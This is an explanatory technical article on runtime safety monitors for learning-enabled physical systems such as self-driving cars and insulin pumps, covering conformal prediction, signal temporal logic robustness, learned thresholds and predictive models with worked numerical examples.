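# Reference models for runtime safety monitoring of learned dynamical systems

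## What a safety monitor compares a system with

A runtime safety monitor watches a machine while it operates and raises an alarm when the machine is about to become unsafe. Engineers use these monitors on cars, drones and robots whose software contains neural networks, because nobody can predict everything such a machine will do. The monitor compares the machine's current behaviour with a reference model, which can be a formal requirement, a learned model of how the machine behaves, or a store of past examples. Research papers use narrower names for the reference model, such as specification, predictor or memory.

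A learning-enabled system is a controlled physical system in which at least one part, such as perception, prediction or control, is a trained model. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, and its trajectory is the sequence of states over time. The controller turns sensor readings into commands. The environment is everything outside the machine that affects it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) simulates an F1Tenth, a small racing car popular in research. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, a speed and a heading. Its controller is a neural network that reads 21 lidar beams (laser distance measurements) and returns a steering command. Its environment is a square loop of corridor, 1.5 metres wide and 20 metres long on each side.

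### Why checks before deployment leave a gap

Before release, engineers can test such a system by running it on a finite number of cases, or verify it by proving a property for every behaviour of a mathematical model of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither fully assures safety. The space of possible behaviours is too large for tests to cover, and a proof holds only for the model and assumptions chosen at design time. Proof tools also struggle with large networks, and even a proof about one network establishes little about the whole car, since failures often arise where perception, planning and control interact. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, lists hazards that arise only during operation, including slipping objects, people who walk into the work area and sensors that fail.

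NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, reviewed six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars, near San Francisco, drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had installed new software on all those capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three more within days of a further software update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California barred the cars from its freeways, though Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries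 from the closed-lane events.

A runtime monitor might not have stopped these cars. The filing gives two possible causes: the software gave other freeway hazards too much priority, or it failed to recognise the construction zone at all. A monitor with its own rule about closed lanes might have caught the misplaced priority, but it would have missed an unrecognised zone too if it relied on the same perception software. *Physical AI* warns that such shared failures can disable several safeguards at once.

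### The monitor's loop

For as long as the system runs, a monitor repeatedly reads the latest state, compares recent behaviour with its reference, and raises an alarm if the behaviour fails the comparison. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that a monitor alone can only detect faults, not intervene. Their design therefore combines it with two controllers. The performance controller does the job well but may be faulty. The backup controller does less, but it is known to be able to keep the system safe if it takes over in one of a certain set of states. At every time step, decision logic chooses between them. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture.

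The backup might brake, hover or hold the machine to a low speed. Zheng and colleagues also describe shielding, a milder intervention in which the safeguard rejects or alters a single dangerous command and leaves the main controller in charge. Other systems send the alarm to a person. *Physical AI* adds that a safe stop does not finish the task, so a robot that has put down its load still needs a way to decide whether it can carry on.

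A monitor must raise an alarm while the system can still avoid a violation. A car heading for a wall reaches a point some distance before the wall after which no braking or steering can prevent a crash, and an alarm after that point is too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers write down, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

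Abate and colleagues restrict their method to safety properties, which are requirements whose violations always show up within a finite stretch of behaviour. "Never come within 0.3 metres of a wall" is a safety property because a single moment too close to a wall violates it. No finite stretch can violate "Reach the goal eventually", since the car might still arrive however long it has wandered. Even for a safety property, a monitor usually can't reach a verdict from the record of an unfinished run. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that a monitor can reach an answer sooner and more reliably if it predicts how the run will continue.

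### What counts as safe, and what happens next

A useful reference therefore has to specify both what counts as safe and what the system will do over the next few moments. In the corridor example, Lin and colleagues require the car to stay more than 0.3 metres from every wall over a horizon of five time steps, which is the stretch of future that the monitor judges. Suppose the car is now 0.50 metres from the left wall (an invented figure). Applied to this state alone, the requirement gives a margin of 0.20 metres, whether the car is running parallel to the wall or turning into it.

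A trajectory predictor, a learned model that takes recent states and returns the expected next ones, can tell these situations apart. For the turning car, it might return distances of 0.46, 0.42, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.26 metres over the next five steps. The same forecast would be harmless if the engineers had set the limit at 0.2 metres, so the monitor must also check it against the requirement. Here the smallest predicted distance is 0.04 metres below the limit, so the monitor should raise an alarm now, while the car is still safe. In practice, engineers write the requirement in a formal language such as signal temporal logic (STL), which reduces a whole trajectory to a single margin like this one.

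The predictor has to be learned because the car's next position depends on a neural controller whose behavior nobody has described in usable equations. Lin and colleagues treat the car as a black box. Their predictor takes the last five states and returns the next five, without access to the lidar readings or the controller's inner workings. However, they assume that the monitor knows the car's state and the map without error, which is a generous assumption for a real vehicle.

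### Distribution shift

A learned model is reliable only on data that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use, which are then called out-of-distribution. Lin and colleagues produced this shift in the corridor by removing three or five of the 21 lidar beams, or by adding random noise to the readings. The trajectory predictor takes no lidar input, but the controller steers differently when beams are missing, so the car follows paths unlike those in the training runs. With five beams removed, the average distance between predicted and actual positions roughly doubled, from 0.052 to 0.103.

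Many published methods raise an alarm for unfamiliar behaviour alone, even though such behaviour can be safe. Lin and colleagues tested this approach on the cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations at each setting. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. Under many settings, the trajectories became very improbable relative to the training data while the safety margin stayed high. Stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did reduce safety, but an alarm for unfamiliarity would also have gone off in many runs where the pole stayed up.

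Zheng and colleagues observe that a change in conditions may invalidate an alarm threshold even when the system remains safe, because engineers calibrated the threshold on data from the old conditions. Conformal prediction, the most common way to set such thresholds with a guarantee, has this dependence because its guarantee, in the standard form, assumes that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data.

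### Conformal prediction in its simplest form

No predictor is exactly right, so a monitor that ignores prediction error will sometimes fail to warn of a collision. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to calculate an error margin with a stated probability of being large enough. Lindemann and colleagues set out the basic rule.

Engineers hold back n past runs that played no part in training the predictor. These form the calibration set, and each run contributes one error. In the corridor a natural error is the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance, which is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. The engineers choose a failure probability δ that they can tolerate and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at rank

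⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets, the "ceiling", mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 past errors and δ = 0.1 the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. The next error will be no larger than that with a probability of at least 0.9.

The proof assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. The proof does not depend on how good the predictor is or how its errors are distributed, so a poor predictor also gets a valid margin, though a wide one.

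Adding one to n accounts for the new error. It also means that if n is smaller than (1 − δ)/δ, the rank exceeds the number of errors on the list and the only valid margin is infinite. A δ of 0.1 therefore needs at least 9 past errors, and a δ of 0.01 needs at least 99. Lindemann and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot with noisy sensors, aiming for 95% coverage, meaning that the true value falls inside the predicted range in 95% of cases. Over 500 repetitions, coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000.

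The monitor subtracts the margin from the forecast. If the smallest predicted distance to the wall is 0.36 metres and the margin is 0.08 metres, the cautious estimate is 0.28 metres. This is below the 0.3-metre limit, so the alarm goes off.

The probability is an average over many runs and many possible calibration sets, so it gives no 90% assurance about the run now under way. It also holds only if the errors are exchangeable, and this condition is easily broken. Errors at neighbouring moments of one run resemble each other, so Lin and colleagues built the calibration set for this method by drawing a single stretch at random from each held-out run. This leaves few errors to calibrate with. They held out 15% of their 407 ordinary corridor runs, which gives about 61 errors and makes the margin the 56th smallest for δ = 0.1. Distribution shift also breaks exchangeability. For example, errors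 made with five of the 21 lidar beams dead do not belong in the same ranking as errors made with all of them working.

### Misses, false alarms and their costs

Recall is the share of violations that the monitor warned of, and the miss rate is the remaining share. A false alarm is an alarm with no corresponding violation, and precision is the share of alarms that were not false. Timeliness is the number of time steps from the warning to the violation, so it cannot exceed five with a five-step horizon.

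Because violations are rare, even a monitor that seldom errs can have poor precision. If 20 of 1,000 stretches of driving end in a violation, a monitor that warns of 18 of them has a recall of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1. If it also goes off in 5% of the 980 safe stretches, it produces 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are then correct, a precision of 0.27.

Adding a margin to the forecast raises recall but lowers precision. In the ordinary corridor, Lin and colleagues measured a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.93 and a timeliness of 2.75 steps when the monitor used the bare forecast. With the simple conformal margin, recall rose to 0.66 and timeliness to 3.30, while precision fell to 0.68. Results varied widely over the ten trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is expected because a positive margin can add alarms but never remove them. The recall of 0.66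 is also well below the margin's 90% coverage target. This may be partly because successive moments of a run are not exchangeable, but coverage and recall also measure different things. Coverage counts every moment, including long, easy stretches of straight corridor, whereas recall counts only the moments before a violation, so a predictor that is right at 90% of all moments can still perform badly at the ones that determine recall.

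A safety monitor should not simply err on the side of alarm, partly because people have to answer the alarms. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, note that overly cautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue among staff and so endangered patients. Too many calls for attention can do harm even when staff take every one seriously. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, treating them as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a remote human for confirmation first. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The requests were not strictly false alarms, but needless requests delay answers to necessary ones just as false alarms do. Needless automatic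 fallbacks can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision behind it.

Setting the threshold therefore means trading off competing harms. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends making this trade-off explicit and accounting for missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. Guarantees differ in which of these they limit. The conformal margin limits how often a forecast is too optimistic, but it does not limit false alarms. The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) keeps the probability of a false alarm during a run below a level chosen in advance. It checks whether a learned barrier certificate, a function whose values separate safe states from unsafe ones, still holds in use.

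## Writing the safety requirement as a formula that returns a number

A monitor can warn of violations only if somebody has defined exactly what a violation is. "Keep a safe distance from the walls" doesn't specify how far, for how long or from which walls. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, can state such requirements exactly. An STL formula is either true or false of a given trajectory. It also has a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. The magnitude of this value grows with the margin of satisfaction or violation.

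### Predicates and operators

The simplest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality about the state at one moment. "The car is more than 0.3 metres from the wall" becomes d > 0.3, where d is that distance in metres. "Not", "and" and "or" build larger formulas from predicates and have their usual meanings, and "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B".

Temporal operators apply a formula over an interval [a, b], counted in time steps from the present. The formula always[0,4] (d > 0.3) is true now if the distance d exceeds 0.3 metres at the present step and at each of the next four. The formula eventually[0,4] (d > 0.3) is true if the distance exceeds 0.3 metres at one or more of those steps. The formula A until[0,4] B requires B to be true at some step in the interval and A to be true at every step before that. Lin and colleagues suggest using "until" to make a car drive slowly until it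 is far enough from an obstacle.

Operators can also sit inside one another. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, a paper on monitoring software, give a typical case: over the next 100 minutes, whenever a temperature T rises above 100 degrees, it must drop below 90 within five minutes. In STL this is

always[0,100] (if T > 100 then eventually[0,5] (T < 90)).

### From a trajectory to a single number

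The robustness value comes from a few rules, which a program applies from the innermost part of the formula outwards.

| Formula | Robustness value at step t |
|---|---|
| d > 0.3 | d − 0.3, using the distance at step t |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] A | the smallest value of A from step t + a to step t + b |
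| eventually[a,b] A | the largest value of A from step t + a to step t + b |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because one failure is enough to violate them. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough to satisfy them.

Suppose a predictor outputs distances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.36 metres between the car in the corridor and the wall for the next five steps, numbered 0 to 4. Subtracting the limit of 0.3 metres gives margins of 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06. The robustness of the formula always[0,4] (d > 0.3) is the smallest margin, 0.06, so the predicted path satisfies the requirement with six centimetres to spare. With a limit of 0.4 metres, the robustness would be −0.04, which is a violation.

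Lin and colleagues apply the same rule to several walls at once, taking the smallest margin over all walls and all steps. They chose the 0.3-metre limit to match the reward function used to train the car's controller. In a second simulation, of a race car among other vehicles, they set the limit at 5.4 metres for the same reason. A monitor for a real car would need limits that reflect the car's braking and steering.

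"Until" combines the minimum and maximum operations. Suppose a car must stay below 2 metres per second until it is more than 1 metre from an obstacle, and that over four steps its speeds are 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.4 and its distances 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 (invented figures). The speed margins are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, and the distance margins are −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For each step, the program takes the smallest of the distance margin at that step and the speed margins at all earlier steps. This gives −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The robustness is the largest of these, 0.2. Speeding at the fourth step does not violate the requirement, because the car was already more than 1 metre from the obstacle at the third.

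Definitions of "until" differ slightly between papers. Lin and colleagues require the speed limit to hold at the moment of the switch as well, which lowers the result to 0.1. Papers also differ on a robustness of exactly zero. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) counts it as satisfaction, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. Both points are worth checking when moving a formula from one tool to another.

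### What a single number leaves out

A minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a car that stays 0.36 metres from the wall for all five steps has the same robustness, 0.06, as the car that started 0.9 metres away and is heading towards the wall.

A plain average would tell them apart, but it could be positive even if the car crossed the limit at one step. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) avoids this with a mixture of arithmetic and product-based means, which count every moment and every part of the formula while keeping the sign correct. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth functions that also keep the sign correct. Smoothness mainly helps programs that search for good trajectories, because small changes in the trajectory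 then change the score gradually. A monitor that checks only the sign gains nothing from either method. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* describes the minimum and maximum as still the most common choice in testing and monitoring.

A more practical problem is that the robustness can depend on the choice of units. The "until" example compared metres with metres per second, and the cartpole formula of Lin and colleagues takes the smaller of two margins, one in degrees of tilt (limit 12) and one in units of cart position (limit 2.4). Suppose the pole leans 10 degrees and the cart is 0.5 units from the centre. The margins are 2 and 1.9, so the cart determines the robustness, although it is only a fifth of the way to its limit and the pole is five sixths of the way to its own. Measuring the angle in radians would reduce the pole's margin to 0.035 in the same state,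 so the pole would determine the robustness instead.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that a robustness value computed from mixed quantities has no direct physical meaning. They advise first dividing each quantity by a known operating range. In the cartpole, dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.17 for the pole and 0.79 for the cart, correctly showing that the pole is closer to its limit. Rescaling by positive factors never changes the sign of the robustness, so the choice of scale does not affect a verdict of safe or unsafe. The scale does matter when a monitor subtracts an error margin from the robustness, because an error margin calibrated in one set of units is wrong in another.

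### When the trajectory is unfinished

A formula's length is how far the trajectory must extend past its starting point before the formula's value is final. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for calculating it. A predicate has length zero. "And" has the length of its longer part. A temporal operator adds the upper end of its interval to the length of the formula inside it. The corridor formula therefore has length 4 and needs five states, from step 0 to step 4. The temperature formula has length 105 minutes, because the temperature has five minutes to come back down after a rise in the hundredth minute. An "always" with no upper limit has infinite length, so a monitor that waits for a complete trajectory never reaches a verdict.

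Deshmukh and colleagues developed a method that lets a monitor draw conclusions before a run ends. It returns two bounds, the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation of the run could produce. For a step that has already happened, both bounds on a predicate equal its measured margin. For a future step, they are the lowest and highest margins possible. The program then applies the usual rules to the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately.

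In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the distance to the left wall must be between 0 and 1.5 metres, so any margin not yet measured must be between −0.3 and 1.2 metres. If the five distance measurements arrive one at a time, the bounds change as follows.

| Step | Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Bounds on the robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 to 0.40 |
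| 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 exactly |

The verdict remains undecided until the last step, because the car could still hit the wall at any remaining step. If the distance at step 3 had been 0.25 metres, the upper bound would have dropped to −0.05, and the monitor could have reported a violation without waiting for step 4.

Deshmukh and colleagues used this to stop simulations as soon as the outcome was settled, which saved 10% to 20% of simulation time in most of their experiments. It is less useful for preventing accidents, because the upper bound of an "always" formula falls below zero only after the car has crossed the limit. The bounds are also very loose, since they allow the car to jump from 0.42 metres to the wall in a single step. Warning of a violation in advance therefore requires predicted states, and Deshmukh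 and colleagues caution that nobody can formally trust a value that depends on predictions.

Another weakness of the bounds is that the upper bound is a minimum and can never rise as more data arrive, so it can hide both a recovery and a later violation. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. The vehicle breaks the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the upper bound has fallen to −5. The bound stays there even though the vehicle slows to a legal speed at time 35 and speeds again between 40 and 45. Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that calculates at each instant how far the current value is from contributing to a violation, so its output recovers when the vehicle slows down and registers the second violation. Lin and colleagues' monitor largely avoids the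 problem because it starts a new five-step window at every time step, so old violations drop out.

Keeping the bounds up to date also takes more computing than waiting for a complete window. On a laptop, Thomsen and colleagues timed a nested formula that looks 1,100 steps ahead. Processing each new measurement took 0.29 microseconds when the monitor waited for all the data and 469 microseconds when it maintained bounds. For an "until" over 1,000 steps, the times were 4.4 and 2,730 microseconds. A delay of 2.7 milliseconds is easily short enough for a system that takes one reading a second, but too long for one that takes a thousand.

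### Learning the thresholds from faulty runs

Engineers can often describe a dangerous situation without knowing the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues faced this problem with the artificial pancreas, in which a controller reads a diabetic patient's glucose sensor and sets the rate of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures, loss of consciousness or death, and too little can damage tissue. Because the body responds slowly, a monitor that checks the pump commands can warn long before the glucose reading looks alarming. In one of their simulated systems, about three hours passed on average between a fault in the controller and a hazardous state.

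The team first analysed the hazards by hand, picking out combinations of glucose level, insulin on board (insulin already injected and still active), the trends in both, and the pump command that could lead to harm. This produced 12 STL rules. One applies when glucose is below its target and falling while insulin on board is above some threshold and not falling. Under those conditions, keeping the pump at its present rate will probably lead to an insulin overdose within a certain time. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the conditions and the command both match a rule.

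To find the thresholds, the team injected faults into simulated controllers, for example by freezing an input, forcing a value to its maximum or setting an output to zero. They simulated 882 faults for each of 20 virtual patients. Between 34% and 39% of the faults led to a hazard, which the team identified using a published index of glucose risk. An optimisation program then fitted each threshold to the hazardous runs, using a penalty that grows exponentially if the threshold leaves a hazardous run outside the rule but only about linearly if the rule is looser than necessary. The fitted rules are therefore tight but cover nearly all the hazardous runs.

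The team also wrote six similar rules for OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, and tested them in simulated traffic. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The physical model in the second column predicts the patient's next glucose value or whether the car is about to brake hard.

| Simulator | Physical model | Rules without learned thresholds | Rules with learned thresholds |
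|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym (10 patients) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| UVA-Padova (10 patients) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| OpenPilot | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Learning the thresholds helped in every case, most of all in the car, where it cut the false alarm rate from 29% to under 1%. The rules' advantage over other methods is less consistent. The physical model did almost as well as the rules in one of the two patient simulators, and a neural network trained on the same driving data scored 0.99. However, the rules are much easier to inspect than the network and ran in a few microseconds, compared with about 18 milliseconds for the network.

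The pancreas monitor also missed 27% of hazards when its thresholds were learned only from fault-free runs, compared with 2% after training on faulty ones. Thresholds fitted to each patient gave an F1 score of 0.96, but thresholds learned from some patients and applied to others gave 0.89, so a new patient would start with a less accurate monitor. On records from a clinical trial with 168 patients, the rules scored 0.86. This is probably a better guide to performance in use than the simulation results, because the simulated test faults were of the same kinds as the training faults.

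Zhou and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the rules and tampered with the controller only when no rule applied. These attacks caused no hazards with the learned thresholds, but some succeeded when the team changed the car rules to use a threshold below one second for the time gap to the vehicle ahead. An attacker could also succeed by finding a dangerous situation that the hazard analysis had overlooked, and an accidental fault could lead to such a situation too.

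### Learning whole formulas over what the sensors can measure

The pancreas monitor cannot measure insulin on board, but it can calculate it from the pump's history. A car that relies on a camera has no comparable equation for its true distance from an obstacle. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, use a simulator, where every quantity is known. They write the requirement in terms of the true distance and use it to label each simulated run safe or unsafe. They keep only what the car's sensors recorded, cut off the last 100 steps, and search for an STL formula that separates the two groups. Because the last 100 steps are missing, the formula has to rely on earlier signs that a run will be unsafe. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) defines STL inference as the general task of learning a formula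 from runs labelled as desired or undesired.

In one test, a car with a camera followed a black lead car past a roadside box that could confuse its vision system and draw it off course. In the other, the car had to change lanes before reaching three traffic cones. Each test used 2,000 runs for training and 400 for evaluation. About 15% of the runs were unsafe in the first test and 5% in the second.

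The search begins with a random formula of at most seven operators and predicates and fits its numerical values to the data. It then repeatedly replaces a random part of the formula. It keeps changes that reduce the errors and, especially early on, some that do not, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre formula. Unsafe runs are so rare that a formula that classified every run as safe would be right 95% of the time in the cone test. Nesterini and colleagues therefore score each formula by adding the share of safe runs misjudged to the share of unsafe runs misjudged, with a heavy penalty if either exceeds 70%. The final monitor consists of ten formulas, each learned from 200 runs. It adds their robustness values and predicts a violation if the total is not positive. The sum is meaningful only because the team first rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1.

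In the lead-car test, this monitor caught 53 of 69 unsafe runs on average, with a precision of 0.95. In the cone test, its recall was 0.96 and its precision 0.81. Three earlier methods caught at most two of the 69 unsafe runs, and one of them had learned the formula "true", which classifies every run as safe. Much of the improvement probably comes from the scoring, since the earlier methods minimise the overall number of errors. The drawback is training time, which was 16 hours for the lead-car monitor and 1.3 hours for the cone monitor. When the team cut off only 50 steps in the cone test, the monitor made no errors, but they suspect a warning this late may not leave enough time to avoid the crash.

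One of the learned formulas was

eventually[321,∞) always (number of black pixels < 37.6).

On a finite recording that runs past step 321, "eventually always" depends only on the last frame, so the formula in effect checks whether the latest camera image contains fewer than 38 black pixels. This count is a sensible stand-in for distance in a simulation where the lead car is black, because a black car fills more of the image when it is closer, but it would be of little use behind a white car or at night. Nesterini and colleagues expect their monitors to work on real roads because the formulas are short and abstract, but both tests used simulated cars and assumed sensors without random noise. Where no measure as simple as a pixel count exists, engineers can define a predicate by example images.

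### Requirements that are wrong or incomplete

A monitor can calculate robustness perfectly and still miss an accident if the formula is wrong. The corridor formula covers only walls, so its robustness can stay positive while the car drives into a person.

There are also requirements that STL cannot express. Chalupa and colleagues give the example of a signal that must return, after a disturbance, to the value it had before. STL cannot store the earlier value for comparison. They give robustness values and a monitoring method for a richer language, signal first-order logic, in which a formula can refer to an unknown value or time. In one example, a signal must stay within 0.5 of some constant level for 8 time units, starting at most 10 units after a switch. The steadiest 8-unit stretch they found after one switch varied by 1.25. The permitted band is 1.0 wide, so the signal exceeded it by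 0.125 on each side, and the robustness was −0.125.

More often, STL can express the requirement, but the formula someone writes does not mean what they intended, and people are poor at noticing this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them experienced in formal methods, to check formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each formula restricted the blue team's plans, and it was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants judged validity correctly 45% of the time. Half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

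Participants tended to err in the more dangerous direction. They usually recognised a valid formula, but when a formula allowed blue to lose, they approved or misjudged it more often than they judged it correctly. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but were also particularly prone to overconfidence. Most safety formulas in this section are simpler than those in the experiment, which had 17 to 49 symbols, and may be easier to check. But Nesterini and colleagues assessed the readability of their learned formulas themselves and left a study with outside users for later. Siu and colleagues also found that, of 25 papers that described temporal-logic formulas as understandable to people, none had tested this on anyone but its own authors. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

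## Predicting the next few seconds with a model of the system

To warn of a violation in advance, a monitor needs a model of the system that predicts the rest of its trajectory. Engineers can build one from equations of motion, from recordings of past trajectories, or from simulated runs that include states the sensors cannot measure.

### Known equations and the feasible set

*Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) assumes a known equation for the next state, given the present state and the control command, and known limits on the command. The monitor checks whether any permitted sequence of commands could still satisfy the signal temporal logic formula. The states from which such a sequence exists form the feasible set for that time step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the current state is outside it.

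One of their examples is a heated room. The outside temperature is 0 degrees, the heater is at 55 degrees, and a room at temperature x will be at

0.94x + 0.08(55 − x)u

one minute later, where u is the position of the heater valve, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The formula requires the room to reach 20 to 25 degrees within 8 minutes and to stay in that range from minute 10 to minute 15.

A program finds the feasible sets by working backwards from the deadline. A room that has not yet been in the range must be at 20 degrees or more by minute 8. With the valve fully open, its temperature after one minute is 0.86x + 4.4, so it must have been at 18.1 degrees or more at minute 7. The same calculation gives 16.0 degrees at minute 6, 13.5 at minute 5 and 10.5 at minute 4. A room below 10.5 degrees at minute 4 will miss the deadline however far the valve is opened. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulated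 runs, the monitor raised an alarm at minute 4 because the room was too cold. A monitor without the equation could not have reached a verdict at that point.

All this computation happens before deployment. If a formula has several parts, the program computes a feasible set for each combination of parts that could still be unfinished at each step. During operation, the monitor tracks which parts are unfinished and checks whether the current state is in the corresponding set.

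This bookkeeping works only if no temporal operator contains another. Han, Li and Yin (2026), in *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic*, extend the method to formulas such as

always[0,10] (eventually[0,5] (20 ≤ x ≤ 25)),

which requires that, from every minute between 0 and 10, the room is in the comfortable range at some point in the next five minutes. A comfortable reading at minute 7 counts towards all the windows that start between minutes 2 and 7. The monitor therefore has to record, for every predicate and every time step, whether the predicate was true, was false or is not yet known. Each possible record has its own feasible set.

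In the worst case, the number of possible records reaches 2^(nT) for n predicates over T steps, which is 32,768 for one predicate over 15 steps and about a billion for two. Checking the current state remains fast, but the preparation is practical only for short formulas with few predicates. Han and colleagues also exclude "or" between temporal formulas, which rules out the earlier formula about temperatures above 100 degrees, at least as written, because its "if ... then" is logically equivalent to an "or".

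Han and colleagues prove that their monitor produces no false alarms and misses no violations. The proof requires an exact equation and exact feasible sets, but for most nonlinear systems a program can only approximate the sets. Yu and colleagues note that a set that is too large causes missed violations and one that is too small causes false alarms, and they recommend the smaller set for safety-critical systems. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

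A more basic limitation is that an exact feasible set produces an alarm only when no command can prevent the violation, which is too late for a backup controller to keep the system safe. The alarm can still help to limit damage or change plans. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the monitor detects 9.5 minutes into a spacecraft's approach that the spacecraft cannot reach its target zone in time, so engineers can reschedule the rest of the mission. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, because it means only that some sequence of commands would avoid a violation, and a neural controller may send a different one.

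Yu and colleagues also compute the set of states from which every sequence of commands satisfies the formula. An alarm triggered when the system leaves this stricter set would come early, but the set is often too small to be useful. In the heated room example, a temperature between about 21.3 and 24.0 degrees at minute 14 guarantees compliance at minute 15. At minute 13, the equation gives a range only about a tenth of a degree wide, because bad heater commands can soon push the room out of the comfortable range from almost any temperature. In two of the other examples, most of these sets are empty.

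### Neural predictors and their uncertainty

An earlier warning requires predicting what the controller will actually do. Lin and colleagues' trajectory predictor learns to do this from recorded runs, but it returns a single path and does not indicate how far the real path might stray from it.

This uncertainty matters especially when a person is part of the system. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) predicts the blood glucose of simulated diabetic patients, which depends on when and what the patients eat. Its predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network for sequences. It takes the last 30 minutes of data, including glucose readings, meals and insulin doses, and predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes in three-minute steps.

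To estimate the uncertainty, Dong and colleagues turn the LSTM into an approximate Bayesian network, which returns a distribution instead of a single value. They run it 30 times on the same input, randomly disabling some of its connections each time so that the predictions differ. At each future step, they fit a normal distribution to the 30 predictions and take the range that contains its middle 95%. These ranges form a tube, which they call a flowpipe, around the expected path.

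The monitor applies the usual STL rules separately to the lower and upper edges of the tube, which gives a robustness interval. Suppose glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL, and the tube runs from 60 to 80 at one step and from 40 to 65 at a later one. The margins are −10 to 10 at the earlier step and −30 to −5 at the later one. If the margins at all other steps are higher, taking the minimum along each edge gives a robustness interval of −30 to −5, so every path in the tube violates the requirement. Without the later step, the interval would be −10 to 10, and some paths in the tube would comply while others would not.

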